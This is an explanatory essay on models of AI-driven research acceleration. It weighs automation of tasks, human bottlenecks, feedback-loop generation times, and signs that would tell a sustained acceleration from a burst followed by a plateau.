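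The next stretch will be harder. When AI does almost nothing, a few newly automated tasks change the ratio enormously. Another 100-fold rise in AI labour would require the share of work that AI leads to rise from 26% to 78% if σ is 0.5, and to 90% if σ is 0.3. But AI labour may also grow more slowly from now on, because OpenAI can't raise the share of its computing power that goes to coding another 100-fold if that share is already above 1%.

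### If some tasks always need people

If AI can never do some essential tasks, the ratio of human-only to automated tasks eventually stops falling while AI labour keeps growing, and the condition fails. Output then approaches a ceiling, which can be very high. Tadepalli derives it as (1 − f)^(−1/(1−σ)) times what people could produce alone.

| Tasks that always need people | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
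| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 27 times | 100 times | 370 times |
| 3% | 150 times | 1,100 times | 8,000 times |
| 1% | 720 times | 10,000 times | 130,000 times |

In AI research, this is a ceiling on research effort. The technology can keep improving after effort reaches it, but its percentage growth slows. If λ and β both equal 1, the 1,100-fold rise in effort could at first make progress up to 1,100 times as fast. But each doubling of the technology halves the growth rate, so growth returns to its starting rate after about ten doublings and keeps falling. If β is 0.5, this takes about 20 doublings. So although a single task that nobody can automate rules out permanent acceleration, the technology could improve about a million-fold before growth falls back to its starting rate.

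Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* argues that rapidly automating part of the economy, for instance within ten years, could cause a short surge of explosive growth even if substantial human bottlenecks remain. The growth rate depends on how fast automation happens. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5 and abundant AI labour, automating 68% of tasks would raise output about tenfold. Growth would average 33% a year if that took eight years and 2.9% if it took 80.

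### Why growth also depends on generation time

Automation removes the need for people, but a fully automated laboratory still has to wait for its new chip to come back from the factory. If every pass around a feedback loop takes at least some minimum time, growth can't reach infinity at a finite date. Ord works out how quickly the generation time must shrink for growth to be hyperbolic.

In Solomonoff's toy model of chip progress, each pass takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many passes fit into four years. Even if each added only the same small amount to the technology's level, that level would reach infinity.

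Now suppose the passes take one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter, and so on. These times also shrink towards zero, but too slowly for their total to stay finite. Ten passes take 2.9 years and a million take 14.4. Only finitely many passes are finished by any given date, so the technology stays finite at every date, however much each pass adds.

Growth can still be faster than exponential. If each pass through the feedback loop took a year and squared the level of the technology, that level would go from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 in four years. Growth between exponential and hyperbolic is a narrow special case in the usual continuous equations, but Ord shows that it becomes the normal form of very fast growth when feedback takes time.

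His argument can help identify in practice what would end an acceleration. Suppose the first pass takes a year, each later pass takes 10% less time than the one before, and every pass makes AI 50% better. Mathematically, AI would become infinitely good after ten years. But if no pass can take less than a month, the acceleration stops after 9.2 years, when AI is about 17,000 times as good as at the start. It then improves at a constant rate of about 130-fold a year until it approaches some other limit.

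The two curves are identical for those first nine years, so nobody could tell from the record of progress alone which one it is following. But an engineer might know why a pass can't take less than a month.

Ord finds it quite plausible that growth would speed up as machines replaced people in the feedback loop, then settle at a much faster exponential rate, and finally level off.

### Chains with fast and slow loops

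The feedback loops that could speed up AI research run at very different speeds. An AI system can redesign the tools and instructions around a model in seconds. Improving how developers train models takes months, and Ord estimates that designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography would take decades. He expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes, because they cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research.

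In a simple hypothetical case, developers improve AI software every four weeks, and a chip twice as good arrives every two years. The first software improvement on a new chip raises performance by 5%, and each later gain is a tenth smaller than the last because the easiest changes come first. By the time the next chip arrives, software has added 59%, and the new chip creates fresh room for improvement. Overall performance grows by 78% a year.

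If the software loop ran twice as fast, growth would rise only to 81%, because software developers would mostly reach the same limit sooner. If a new chip arrived every year instead of every two, growth would rise to 189%.

Now suppose progress also depends on a loop that takes decades. Engineers can design only five such generations of chips before they need a new manufacturing technology, which takes 20 years to develop. Progress is rapid for about ten years, then nearly stops for the next ten. Growth averages about 33% a year over the 20 years. Designing chips faster would start the pause earlier but wouldn't end it any sooner.

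For growth to keep accelerating in such a chain, AI would have to repeatedly shorten the slow loops or find ways to do without them. Partial shortcuts, such as faster chip design or drug discovery, help less than they seem to. Some of the delay is also political. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

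More research doesn't overcome a fixed delay, so a loop can amplify itself and still grow too slowly for most people to call it an explosion. Burtsev models a loop in which each improvement leads to further improvements after one development cycle. Suppose an extra improvement produces another one 1.5 times as large. However much computing power and effort developers add, the gain from that improvement can then grow by at most 125% a year with a six-month cycle, 22% with a two-year cycle, and 4% with a ten-year cycle.

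### Three possible outcomes

Automation and generation time together lead to three broad outcomes. In one, a slowdown, AI still improves, but its effect on growth fades because slow processes and tasks done by people increasingly determine the pace.

| | Sustained acceleration | Burst, then plateau | Slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks only people can do | Disappear faster and faster | Disappear quickly, then stop disappearing | Disappear too slowly |
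| AI's cost share | Holds steady or rises | Holds up at first, then falls | Falls even as AI use spreads |
| Generation times | Keep falling, in slow loops too | Fall until they reach a minimum | Fall mainly in fast loops |

"Plateau" can mean that the technology stops improving or only that its growth stops accelerating. The difference could be large for people living through it. In Ord's sequence, growth stays at its highest rate for a while before the technology levels off.

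Simulations by Burtsev show how much bursts can differ. All assume a six-month development cycle and approach the same ceiling on AI capability. Without AI feedback, getting from 50% to 80% of the way to the ceiling takes 72 years. With feedback too weak to amplify itself, it takes 53 years. Feedback just strong enough to amplify itself for a time shortens this to 12 years, and the strongest feedback shortens it to less than six months. In every run where feedback becomes self-amplifying, it later weakens because the remaining improvements get harder to find. Burtsev chose the numbers for illustration, so they are not forecasts, but the simulations show that progress toward a fixed ceiling can still be abrupt.

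He also finds that rapid progress is poor evidence of self-amplification. In one comparison, research groups that put in 50% more effort but shared fewer improvements reached the halfway point after 9.0 years, compared with 9.75 for the groups that shared more. They then took another 4.5 years to reach the 80% point, while the groups that shared more took 2.8 and got there first.

### Early signs

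A temporary burst of progress looks the same as a sustained acceleration until something limits it, so it is most useful to measure the tasks and steps that are improving most slowly.

One useful measure is automation by type of task. Average automation can rise for years as AI takes over the easy tasks, while the tasks that will eventually limit output don't change. To detect this, companies would need to track a fixed list of tasks and report each type separately. Anthropic has such data behind its index, but Tadepalli points out that it published only overall shares, not the list or the rating for each task. If the hardest types were catching up, that would be much better evidence for a sustained acceleration than another rise in the average.

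The cost share of the slow steps can show a bottleneck earlier than output does. When automation stops at two-thirds in the example above, output still grows by a third in the following year, which looks like success. But AI's cost share has already dropped from 50% to 33%, and people's share has risen by the same amount. Companies can look for the same sign in their spending on test equipment, memory or clinical trials. If an input takes up a growing share of a company's budget while other inputs become much more plentiful, it is probably becoming the bottleneck.

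Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures on how much AI companies spend on running AI for their own research. Spending also reflects what managers believe, and they may pay for AI labour now because they expect it to be useful later. As a cheap alternative, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or twice both. If doubling either one alone would help little but doubling both would help a great deal, staff and computing power are strong complements.

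Cycle times would show whether slow loops are speeding up too. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for a model's initial training and its later training on tasks with checkable answers. Doubling times alone are not enough, because they can fall when each pass achieves more, even if it takes just as long. For the wider chain, it would help to track the time from a new chip design to a working data centre, and from a new drug target to an approved drug. If software cycles fell from months to weeks while these times barely changed, that would point to a burst.

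The most informative number for the loop within AI software research may be how quickly AI gets cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing this number would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether growth explodes, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove only 24%. But to support a forecast of explosive growth, rapid efficiency gains would have to come with evidence that a shortage of computing power for experiments wasn't holding research back.

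Ord shows that whether growth reaches infinity depends on the loop's behaviour at every later level of the technology, so even perfect measurements of today's loop would not settle the long-run outcome. A loop that is too weak now could become strong enough later, and a strong one could weaken. He therefore recommends also tracking how the returns are changing and how far generation times could still fall.
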